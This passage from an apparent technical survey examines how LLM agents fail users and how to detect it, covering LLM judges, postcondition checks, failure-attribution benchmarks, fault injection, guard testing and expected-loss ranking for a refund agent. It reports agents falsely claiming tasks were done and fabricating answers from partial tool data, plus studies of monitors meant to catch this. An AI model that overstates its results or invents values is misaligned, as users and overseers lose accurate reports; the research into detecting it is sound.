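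Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one session, an agent's changes passed 225 tests, and the agent uploaded them to the wrong repository and reported "Done". It delivered them to the right one only after the user questioned the report. In another session, a software plugin passed a test that used a simulated service, and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. In both sessions, the tests did not cover what the user needed.

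*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to verify that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete, but the user then got an error because the database lacked a column. Asking the agent to check again is therefore a weak safeguard unless the agent tests the feature by using it as a user would.

### When LLM judges help

Several recent studies found that judges can do useful work.

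| Study | Judge | What it could read | What it had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Five models | The trace | Whether the agent completed the task | AUROC of 0.64 at best |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | The trace, the policy and the expected result | Specific violations | People confirmed 94–95% of the corrupt successes it found in airline tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | The report and the trace | Claims that the trace did not support | Found 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct |
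| *RUIBench* | A fresh model | The final images | Whether the task had failed | Recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's |

In the three more favourable studies, the judges had either a more specific question or a direct view of the result. The best evidence that the question matters comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare each claim with the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims this way. When the same model was simply asked to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and its alarms were correct less often.

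The favourable results have gaps. Cao and colleagues checked the violations that GPT-5 reported but did not measure how many it missed. The *RUIBench* percentages cover only false claims, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues measured whether the trace supported a claim, so their judge could accept a refund that the payment service had falsely reported as complete. The judges were also models from different generations, so Advani's result may not hold for current ones.

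A judge can check more if it can inspect the outside system. *SCOUT* (2026) uses a checking agent that gathers its own evidence about the final state of a computer. The checker is instructed to judge strictly from that evidence, and not to fail a run merely because it did not see the agent perform an action.

### Limits of postcondition checks

For a refund, reading the payment record is more direct and takes fewer resources than asking a judge to infer what happened. But a postcondition check can give the wrong result if it defines success poorly. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examined programs that score simulated robots and found that some accepted unfinished tasks, for example because the robot passed briefly through the right position. Others rejected finished tasks because the robot had completed them in an unexpected but permitted way.

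A shop's check on refunds could accept a failed refund or reject a correct one. It might accept a refund as soon as the payment appears and miss a reversal an hour later. If the customer paid with both a gift card and a bank card, a check that expects a single $40 payment would reject a correct refund split between them.

Such mistakes also affect the research. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks that penalised legitimate solutions, and *ReIn* (2026) had to filter out unreliable annotations before using the benchmark. Some runs that a benchmark scores as failures may therefore be acceptable, and a judge that accepts them would look less accurate than it is.

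The refund agent needs a postcondition check on every payment and a trace check that it verified the customer's identity. A judge is more useful for checking things that database records don't show, such as whether the agent described the return policy correctly and dealt with everything the customer asked for. The shop should give the judge the policy and the relevant records, and have a person review a sample of the runs it accepts as well as those it flags.

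## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

A postcondition check can show that the shop refunded $65 instead of $40, but not which step caused the mistake. Researchers call the search for that step "failure attribution". It begins with a run known to have failed, so it can't help with a false success that nobody has noticed.

### What a trace has to contain

Many logs record only the model's output. For the wrong refund, such a log would show that the model chose order 5890, but not whether the purchase date was in its input. An engineer reading the log therefore couldn't tell whether the model missed the date or the runtime had cut it to save space, in which case the runtime needs fixing.

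In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much incomplete records hinder the search for the step that caused a failure. They collected 220 failed runs with full inputs, outputs and tool results, and experts marked the responsible step in each. An agent using GPT-4o identified that step in 30% of runs with the full trace, 19% without the inputs to each model call, and 17% when it also lacked the description of the system. The paper calls the rise from 17% to 30% a 76% improvement. That is correct in relative terms, but even with the full trace the agent was wrong in 70% of runs.

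| What to record | In the refund run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each model call | Instructions, the customer's message and earlier results, exactly as the model received them | Did the model have the purchase date? |
| Full output | The search call, including the filter name | Did the model write the wrong name? |
| Raw tool result and status | The order service's reply before the runtime shortens it | Did the service or the runtime lose something? |
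| State changes | The order's version before and after each update | Did a clerk change the order during the run? |
| Versions | The model, prompts, tool descriptions and code | Can someone repeat the run? |
| Links between steps | The order number in the payment came from the search | Where did the wrong value enter? |

Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each agent and its model to copy every message, so they didn't have to change the agents. Such a program doesn't record a clerk changing an order, so state changes need a separate record. Practitioners surveyed by Shah and colleagues wanted traces to include state changes as well as reasoning and tool calls.

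A shop can use an existing format to record its agent's runs. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recorded their agents with OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software that stores each operation as a separate "span". Privacy is a bigger difficulty, because full inputs contain whatever the customer wrote. Replacing sensitive values with codes helps, as long as the same order number always gets the same code so that people can follow it from the search to the payment.

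### One refund with three different steps to blame

Suppose the refund agent's trace has these six steps:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the return policy for furniture instead of kitchenware | Both policies cover faulty goods for a year |
| 2 | Searches for the order with the filter "order_month" instead of "month" | The service ignores the filter and returns order 5890, bought in May for $65 |
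| 3 | Checks for an earlier refund on order 5890 | There is none |
| 4 | Pays $65 on order 5890 | The payment goes through |
| 5 | Records the refund on order 5890 | The record matches the payment |
| 6 | Tells the customer that she will receive $65 | She replies that the leaking kettle cost $40 |

The decisive error is in step 2, since a correct search there would have led to a $40 refund on order 5512. The first error, in step 1, does no harm. The failure becomes visible in step 6, where the agent accurately reports what it has done.

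The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The decisive error is then at step

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Correcting step 4 would also have produced the right refund, so two steps meet the condition and the formula selects the earlier one.

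Which step counts as decisive depends on what may change after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are adjusted to make them correct. Taken literally, this would let someone correct the policy lookup in step 1, also repair the search in step 2, and conclude that step 1 was decisive. It is more useful to let later steps change only in response to the correction. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adopt this rule in *DeFA* and ask whether the run would succeed if it continued from the corrected state.

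Other researchers use different rules, which can select different steps in the same trace. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. The agent could still have noticed the May date after step 2, so their rule selects step 4, when the money leaves. If step 3 had been a check designed to compare the dates, they would blame step 3 for missing the error. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) choose the error that best explains the bad outcome, even if it was not the first. Song and colleagues choose the first failed subtask, which would be step 2. A program that selects step 4 could therefore be marked correct on one benchmark and incorrect on another.

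### Reading, halving and replaying

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and have it pick the step where the run went wrong. A second is to show the model one step at a time, along with everything before it, and stop when the model flags a mistake. A third is to have the model pick the half of the trace that contains the mistake, then split that half and repeat until one step remains.

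The methods differ in how much text the model has to read. In a run of 50 equally long steps, the model reads 50 steps of text if it reads the whole trace at once. Halving takes about six questions and 100 steps of text. Reading step by step can take 50 questions and 1,275 steps of text, because the model rereads the history each time. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4o on 58 logs from Magentic-One, a team of agents with fixed roles.

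| Method | Tokens per log | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Whole trace to choose the agent, then its steps one by one | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

Reading the whole trace helps a model judge which agent was responsible, but the exact step is hard to find in a long text. If the model instead narrows the search by repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error, it can't recover from a wrong choice. If it chooses the correct half 90% of the time, it will make six correct choices in a row only 53% of the time.

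These rankings can change with the traces used. On Chen and colleagues' longer and fuller traces, GPT-4o did best when it read the whole trace at once, naming the exact step in 28% of runs, compared with 17% when it read step by step and 13% when it searched by halving the trace. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts became too long for the model to use well.

A program can test a suspected step by rerunning the task up to that step, correcting the mistake and letting the agent continue. In Chen and colleagues' version, the agent that searches the trace first proposes up to three suspected steps. For each one, the program changes the model's input to steer it away from the mistake, then checks the next three steps. This raised the share of runs in which the exact step was identified from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220.

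One successful replay proves little, because a model can behave differently each time. Suppose the refund agent mislabels the month filter in half of its runs. If someone corrects the harmless policy lookup in step 1 and replays the rest, the refund will be right half the time, which could make step 1 look decisive. The shop therefore has to compare the corrected replays with uncorrected replays from the same point. Testing three suspected steps ten times each would take 30 corrected replays, plus the uncorrected ones. The shop would also need a simulated payment service, or every replay would issue another refund.

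### The first benchmarks

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions requiring research. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per log. The best automatic method identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

Many of the logs have ten steps or fewer. On those, reading the whole log at once gave the right step 13% of the time, while a random choice would be right 19% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three reading methods had close to zero accuracy. The totals were more useful than the individual diagnoses, since every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. Even a correct total should be interpreted carefully because, as Bi and colleagues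 note, a method can often name the right agent just by guessing whichever one usually fails.

TRAIL, also from 2025, tests whether models can find every error in a trace and name its type. Deshpande and colleagues labelled 841 errors in 148 traces, an average of 5.7 per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on location and type combined. Finding every error is harder than naming one step, so this score isn't comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When. The number of errors also depends partly on the study's design, because the researchers gave the software-repair agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

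### What has improved since 2025

Deng and colleagues tested eight methods on Who&When with newer models. The table shows some of their results with GLM-5.2.

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Halving | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% |

Random guessing would find the exact step about 14% of the time across the whole dataset, so a newer model that just reads the trace does only slightly better than chance. Most of the improvement comes from the procedure.

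DeFA first works out which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and asks the model to choose between them. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a correct table, step 16 left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 by following the film from the table to the answer. Showing these connections improves accuracy, which fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when the researchers kept the same list of suspicious steps but hid how the errors had spread.

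DeFA's advantage almost disappears if an approximate answer is enough. Reading the whole trace in a single call comes within three steps of the error nearly as often as DeFA, which takes almost nine calls. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the single call is slightly better by that measure. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may not need DeFA.

Long runs are still difficult to diagnose. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA named the exact step only 17.2% of the time. It reached 80.3% on 300 text traces from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but those traces are much easier to diagnose, since the method of reading the whole trace at once reached 69.7% on them.

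Bi and colleagues built AgentScope, a program that checks a trace for ten kinds of failure, such as a repeated loop or an action that contradicts the agent's stated purpose, and then selects the one that best explains the outcome. They tested it by introducing faults into 303 runs that had originally succeeded. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope identified the exact step in 31% of these runs, compared with 3% or less for the simpler methods. On Who&When, however, it was no better than reading step by step with the same model.

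They attribute the difference to the labels, since Who&When generally marks the first mistake and AgentScope often selects a later one. That is probably part of the explanation. But the faults they introduced into their own dataset came from the same list of ten failures that AgentScope looks for, which would favour AgentScope there. In a sample of 20 traces, diagnosis took from 25 seconds for a 4-step run to 750 seconds for a 120-step run, which is acceptable for studying failures afterwards but too slow to run before every payment.

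### Early errors are the hardest to place

Chen and colleagues took their 220 failures from three systems: Magentic-One; Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Components that act on the outside world, by browsing websites or editing code, caused about half or more of the failures. Orchestrators, which plan the work and assign it, caused 18% to 29%. These figures are shares of all failures, so they don't measure how often each component fails.

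In Magentic-One, the method that searched the trace found the exact step for 8% of errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. A late error often leaves a failed call or a contradiction close by, while a poor plan may look reasonable until several later steps have failed. The low accuracy on early errors is a serious weakness because most of Magentic-One's decisive errors occur early. Accuracy varied much less with position in the other two systems, so the pattern may depend on how an agent is organised. It would still be sensible for a person to check the first few steps of the refund agent's failed runs, even when a program attributes the failure to a later step.

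### Does a diagnosis lead to a repair?

*AgentDebug*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method for isolating the error that started a failure and giving the agent corrective feedback. It sorts errors into memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action and system-level operations. Its benchmark consists of labelled failures from simulated household tasks, research questions and online shopping.

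The paper reports 17% higher accuracy at naming the step than the strongest alternative, and a 26% relative improvement in task success from the feedback, which would raise a success rate of 50% to 63%. Task success is an indirect test of the diagnosis, because an agent may succeed on another attempt for reasons unrelated to the advice. Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that diagnoses can help with later work. They used DeFA's diagnoses to revise written instructions for spreadsheet tasks, then tested the agents on 100 other tasks. Success rates were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with instructions from an existing method of analysing failures.

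### Testing a diagnosis on new tasks

A diagnosis can fit one trace perfectly without describing how the agent usually behaves. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds new tasks that should provoke the same mistake. If an agent analysed a data file but stopped before saving its report, the new task might be to query a database and save the result in another format. Both tasks require the agent to deliver a file after finishing a calculation.

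To investigate the wrong refund, the shop could create test customers who had bought two pairs of shoes or two lamps and wanted a refund for the earlier purchase. If the agent mislabelled the filter again, the shop would know the problem was not limited to kettles.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations of failures across 22 combinations of models and runtimes. They aimed for at least three new tasks per explanation and counted a mistake as recurrent if it appeared in at least two thirds of those tasks.

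| Outcome | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Mistake recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks | 20 |
| Mistake recurred in fewer | 26 |
| Mistake never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three new tasks tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough new tasks, about a fifth described a mistake that recurred reliably, and half described one that never recurred. Developers who rewrite a prompt after reading one failed trace may therefore often fix a mistake that would not have recurred.

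A mistake that doesn't recur in the test may still be real. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of attempts and gets three attempts at each of three new tasks. If the attempts are independent, there is a 39% chance (0.9^9) that the mistake never appears. For a rare but expensive error such as a wrong payment, the shop would need many more attempts before dismissing the explanation.

The new tasks also need checking. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, a reviewing model rejected 638 candidates that had passed automatic tests, which tried each task with a correct solution and with no action. The most common problem was a shortcut that let an agent earn credit without doing the work. Two people who checked 30 failures accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to those failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. This supports the descriptions of what the agents did, but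 it doesn't prove that the explanations identify the cause.

### When there is no single decisive step

Evidence from both people and replays supports the objection that many failures may have no single decisive step. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Agreement between Chen and colleagues' annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In both projects, the annotators discussed the difficult cases until they agreed, so the published labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

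Bi and colleagues describe a Who&When run with at least three plausible causes of failure. The official answer is step 4, where a browsing agent retrieved a page of search results without extracting the information it needed. In steps 11 and 15, the agent clicked repeatedly on the same page without learning anything new. Finally, a content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and the run stopped. Correcting step 4 might have prevented the later problems, but nobody can tell from the trace alone.

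Replay provides more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues watched only three steps after each correction because they had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so a correction might not rescue a long run. Their replays can therefore show that a step caused trouble in the steps just after it, but not that correcting it would have made the task succeed. A run with two independent errors may have no decisive error. If the refund agent chose the wrong order and also sent the money to a closed bank account, correcting only one mistake would still leave the customer without the right refund.

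Even when the decisive step is clear, it may be the wrong place for a repair. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the same symptom can come from the agent, a tool or the way the two interact. In the kettle run, making the order service reject unknown filters would protect the shop from every misspelling, whichever model the shop uses.

For each failed refund, the shop should record the step where the wrong value entered, the last step where the agent could have recovered, and the step where somebody noticed. In the example, these are steps 2, 4 and 6. The shop needs to repair step 2 and put any check before step 4.

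## Injecting faults and ranking the stages

Tracing failed refunds can explain only the errors that somebody noticed. To learn what happens to the rest, the shop can use fault injection, which means deliberately putting a known fault into a system to see whether anything catches and repairs it. With an agent, this measures how often the agent or its checks catch a certain kind of error before it does harm, which ordinary logs rarely record.

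### Running an injection test

The tester chooses a fault, inserts it at a known step and lets the run continue. A small program between the agent and its tools can insert the fault by altering a call or a reply, without changing the agent. The payment service has to be a simulation.

| Fault | How to insert it | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Hold back the payment service's reply | Resend with the same key, or hold the refund for a clerk |
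| Empty result | Return no orders for a customer who has two | Search again or ask for the order number |
| Wrong but well-formed value | Return order 5890 instead of 5512 | Notice the May purchase date and search again |
| Stale record | Mark the order as replaced after the agent has read it | Read the order again and stop |
| Duplicate reply | Deliver the supervisor's approval twice | Pay once |

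For each run, the tester records whether the agent noticed the fault, repaired the damage, and told a person, and whether the error reached the customer or the database. These need separate entries because an agent can notice a timeout and still pay twice, or correct a wrong order number by chance when it searches again for another reason.

The tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect. In Kraishan's experiment, two faults affected a single tool, and they occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials because the agent did not always call that tool. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the fault did not occur. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* includes runs in which the fault had no effect in its totals. Its partial-data fault occurred in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result already had only one row. The rate of false answers when data was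 actually damaged is therefore probably higher than the reported 38.3%.

Clean runs need repeating too, because their results vary. When Kraishan ran the same model on the same task twice without a fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a clean run 59.6% of the time. Without the repeated clean runs, the timeout would seem to have changed the outcome of about 40% of runs, when nearly all of that was ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

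*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The program saves paired traces of the clean and faulted runs, but a person still has to compare them.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the shop inserts a stale record in 100 runs and the agent catches it in 80. The standard error of that 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval is

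0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about 72% to 88%.

The agent could therefore be missing between 12% and 28% of stale records, and the damage at the high end would be more than twice that at the low end. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points would take about 246 runs.

This simple formula is unreliable when there are few runs or when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an agent makes no errors in ten runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width. In their study of misplaced tool results, Zhi and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which handles these cases better. Qwen3.8-Max made no errors in ten file-sharing runs, for which the Wilson interval is 0% to 28%. A team that stopped there might have concluded that the model was immune, but when Zhi and colleagues extended the test to 30 runs, the error rate was 7%, with an interval of 2% to 21%.

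All these intervals assume independent runs. A hundred refunds for the same kettle mostly measure how the agent handles that kettle, so the shop should spread its runs over many different requests.

A ranking of faults can also rest on small differences in a small sample. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One part of the study tested each type of fault separately. The agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses calls because it has received too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits have the largest effect.

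But each type had only 80 runs, so the percentages represent 79, 78 and 75 successes. If timeouts and rate limits were equally harmful, a gap of four or more successes would appear by chance about a fifth of the time. Many of the runs may also have contained no fault. The settings Gupta lists for this difficulty level disturb 17.5% of tool calls, so a run with four calls has a 46% chance of having none disturbed. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old.

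In the same study, rewording requests and adding distracting details had a larger effect, lowering Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. A shop should therefore test awkward customer messages as well as broken tools.

### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan's fairest comparison is between timeouts and corrupted values, because both typically occurred at the second step. The corrupted values had the right form, but a number was 20% to 60% off, a list lacked an item or a field had the wrong content. Agents noticed 91.6% of the timeouts. The rate for corrupted values was 58.8%, but this includes some false alarms that agents would have raised anyway. They raised false alarms in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If they did so equally often here, the corruption itself prompted a response in only about 44% of cases: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

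The faults also differ in ways other than visibility, and those differences could explain the gap. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* addressed this by intervening on the same call at the same point and changing only what it returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The misleading content therefore caused much of the harm.

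Telling agents to be careful did little to help. Kraishan told two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they detected corrupted values no more often than before. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction never to invent values reduced the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%. But an agent that treats a partial table as complete has no sign that it is inventing values, and after partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

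Faults can also start on the agent's side of the call. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days off, and compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 25.5 points for the increase. The rate was high even without the fault, partly because the prompt did not list the tools' parameters and many calls failed. Among pairs where every call in the altered run had the right form, the increase was 44.7 points.

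The scoring method matters as much as the number of runs. Gurram measured these increases with a program that computed the correct values and checked the calls and the answer against them. A panel of three LLM judges reviewed the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. The judges had compared each answer with a stored description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which didn't contain the right temperature. A team that used such a judge would conclude that wrong arguments are nearly harmless.

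Faults in messages between agents can also cause failures with no immediate signal. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into messages within teams of agents working on 100 tasks. Of these faults, 15,882 reached their target, and the task failed in 80.2% of those runs. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal, rising to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

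Quiet faults do not always do more damage to the outside system. In Kraishan's tests, runs with a corrupted value ended in the expected state about as often as runs without one. But that measure does not cover what the agent tells the user. If the refund agent misreads a return deadline and gives the customer the wrong date, the shop's database stays correct.

Injection may also make agents look better at catching errors than they are. In Gurram's runs, the model had sent a request about London and received a reply about Manchester, so it could detect the mismatch. If the model had confused the two cities itself, the reply would have matched its request. The shop should therefore include some wrong values that fit everything else in the agent's context.

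### Sabotaging the guards

The checks that are supposed to catch errors need the same treatment. In Wu's personal assistant, 67 automatic checks passed for months without testing anything. Their code was stored in a configuration file under a different field name from the one the program running the checks looked for. For each check, the program instead ran an empty piece of code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass.

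Wu's rule was to break the system deliberately after adding a check, to confirm that the check reacted. One new check did not, and looking for the reason exposed the whole group of 67 empty checks, about 8% of the 827 the system had at the end of the study. Before that discovery, they had seemed to protect the system, because a pass from an empty check looks the same as a pass from a working one.

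The same practice exposed other useless guards. Some searched the system's files for a phrase and found it in their own code. Some tests used sample data that contained the same wrong assumption as the program they tested. Wu also injected 16 larger faults, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected weak points. The guards caught all 16, but only after the first attempts had led to new guards. Since most of the faults had already happened, this result is weak evidence of how the guards would handle new kinds of failure.

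Each of the refund agent's guards needs at least three tests. A $65 payment for order 5890 must be stopped, the correct $40 payment must go through, and if the guard itself crashes, the payment must wait. The second test matters because a guard that blocked everything would pass the other two. Huang and colleagues tested their scoring programs on both cases that should pass and cases that should fail for the same reason. The shop should repeat the tests on a copy of the system after each software update, since an update can disconnect a guard without any visible change.

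### Ranking the stages by expected loss

Once the shop knows how often errors slip through, it can estimate what each stage costs:

expected loss per run = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost if missed

The catch rate is the chance that the agent, a check or a person catches the error in time to prevent the loss. Injection tests can measure this, but the error rate has to come from a random sample of ordinary runs, because in an injection test the tester decides how often the fault occurs. The cost includes the money lost, the staff time and any customers who leave.

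The figures in this table are invented, for a company that sells more expensive goods than kettles and sets its prices in euros.

| Stage | Error rate | Catch rate | Cost if missed | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale state | 1% | 20% | €300 | €2.40 |
| False completion claims | 2% | 30% | €150 | €2.10 |
| Swallowed exceptions | 0.5% | 10% | €400 | €1.80 |
| Tool arguments | 4% | 75% | €100 | €1.00 |

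Wrong tool arguments make up more than half of the errors but only 14% of the total loss of €7.30. The company catches most of them, and the rest are fairly cheap. Even fixing them all would save at most €1.00 per run.

If rereading each record before acting on it raised the catch rate for stale state to 80%, the loss from that stage would fall from €2.40 to €0.60. Stale state would then rank last and false completion claims first, so the company has to recalculate the ranking after each repair. It should also compare the savings with the cost of the work. An afternoon's repair to tool arguments could be worth doing before a three-month repair to stale state.

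### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in manufacturing and other industries have ranked risks in a similar way for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part could fail, along with the effects, causes and existing safeguards. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a detection score of 10 means the safeguards would almost certainly miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

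The three scores correspond to the three parts of the expected-loss formula, but they can produce a different order. A team might reasonably score the same invented stages as follows:

| Stage | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 7 | 5 | 9 | 315 |
| Stale state | 6 | 6 | 8 | 288 |
| False completion claims | 5 | 7 | 7 | 245 |
| Tool arguments | 4 | 8 | 3 | 96 |

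Swallowed exceptions now rank first, up from third. If the team gave stale state a detection score of 9 instead of 8, its total would be 324 and it would rank first again.

The standard criticism is that the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. Wrong tool arguments score 8 for occurrence and swallowed exceptions score 5, a ratio of 1.6, although wrong tool arguments are eight times as common. A rare catastrophe (10 × 2 × 5) and a constant nuisance (2 × 10 × 5) also get the same score of 100. Partly for such reasons, the 2019 joint handbook of the American and German car industry associations replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight.

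Expected loss avoids these problems by using real units, but it is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. Before an agent has served any customers, a company may have no error rates, and writing "1%" would make a guess look like a measurement. The older method is still useful then, mainly because it makes a team go through every stage and ask what could fail and who would notice. The team can put the severe failures first without multiplying anything.

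### How far to trust the order

An error rate based on a few cases is very uncertain. Suppose the company's 0.5% rate of swallowed exceptions came from five affected runs out of 1,000. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.21% to 1.17%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from €0.77 to €4.19 even if the other two figures were exact. That range is wide enough that swallowed exceptions could be either the most expensive stage or the least expensive.

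Some parts of the ranking are much more certain than others. Suppose the company is 95% sure that each of its four loss estimates is within a factor of two of the truth, with independent estimates and log-normal uncertainty. Then there is a 61% chance that stale state costs more than false completion claims, and a 96% chance that it costs more than tool arguments. The company could start with either of the top two, but it can be fairly confident that tool arguments, the most frequent error, should not come first.

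Rare, costly errors are harder to rank. An error that happens once in 100,000 runs, always goes unnoticed and costs €500,000 has an expected loss of €5.00 per run, more than twice that of any stage in the table. The company would probably never see it in testing. If the error doesn't occur in n runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, so showing that it is rarer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without it.

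Averages are also misleading for such losses. Two stages could each have an expected loss of €5.00 per run, even if only one of them could bankrupt the company. It makes sense to deal with possible disasters separately, by limiting what a single run can do. A cap on payments or a backup held by another provider lowers the cost of an error, however often it occurs. The company can test these limits by injecting a disastrous call into a copy of the system, without waiting for the agent to attempt one.

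The formula also treats the stages as separate, although one error may pass through several of them. Suppose half of the losses from false completion claims start with a swallowed exception. The payment fails, the code hides the error, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the company assigns those losses to the stage where the error began, exception handling moves to first place at €2.85 per run, and false completion claims fall to €1.05. Counting the same loss under both stages would overstate the total. Failure mode and effects analysis has a similar weakness because teams usually consider one failure at a time.

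### Where to put the checks

A check has to run while it can still prevent the loss, so payments, deletions and messages to customers need one immediately before they happen.

Checking for errors near where they start may also help. The study of financial-report agents found that planted errors became harder to detect as later agents built on them. Kraishan recommends checking a tool's output when it enters the agent's context, because ordinary error monitoring misses the same quiet faults that agents miss. An early check that catches a wrong value also keeps it out of everything the agent writes afterwards.

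The refund agent needs to compare the purchase date with the customer's message right after the search, and to reread the order's status just before the payment. To see which of its checks catch errors, the shop can inject the same wrong order number at different steps and record where the agent catches it.

A check also needs evidence that the error has not affected. Zhou and colleagues compared teams of agents organised as a chain, a hierarchy or a "flat" group. When a message carrying evidence to the final agents went missing, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others', mainly because its agents could still get the evidence by another route. When the fault affected earlier messages, the difference was less than one point. Switching to the flat design fixed 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching models fixed less than 5%. Their methods for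 recovering lost evidence also stopped working when the same fault reached every route. This is another reason to check a refund against the customer's message and the order database rather than the agent's own summary.

### The price of a check

Checks cost money as well, mostly through delay and false alarms. Suppose the check for stale state raises an alarm in 80% of runs with a stale record and 2% of runs without one, and a clerk spends €10 of working time on each alarm. The alarms then cost about €0.28 per run, while the check saves €1.80. The check would cost more than it saves if it raised false alarms in more than about 17% of runs without a stale record.

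Fewer than three in ten of those alarms would be real, even at the 2% rate. Clerks who mostly see false alarms may start to approve everything, as people do with approval prompts, and the actual catch rate would then fall below 80%. The company can measure the actual rate by occasionally adding a simulated bad refund to the clerks' queue.

How well an automatic monitor works depends on its design. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* first tested a monitor that asked a language model whether the agent had invented its final answer. Of 118 answers this monitor rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. A later version used ordinary code to compare figures in the answer with what the tools had returned, and let the agent revise a rejected answer once. It lowered the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the rate of correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%.

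The better monitor made 6.4 extra model calls per run on average, compared with the agent's 11 steps. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer false answers, but also 5.7 percentage points fewer correct ones. The monitor was least effective against partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A model reviewed the agent's steps only after a visible error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. A total calculated from half a table is also consistent with the half that the agent received. Comparing the number of rows received with the number in the database would catch that error more directly.

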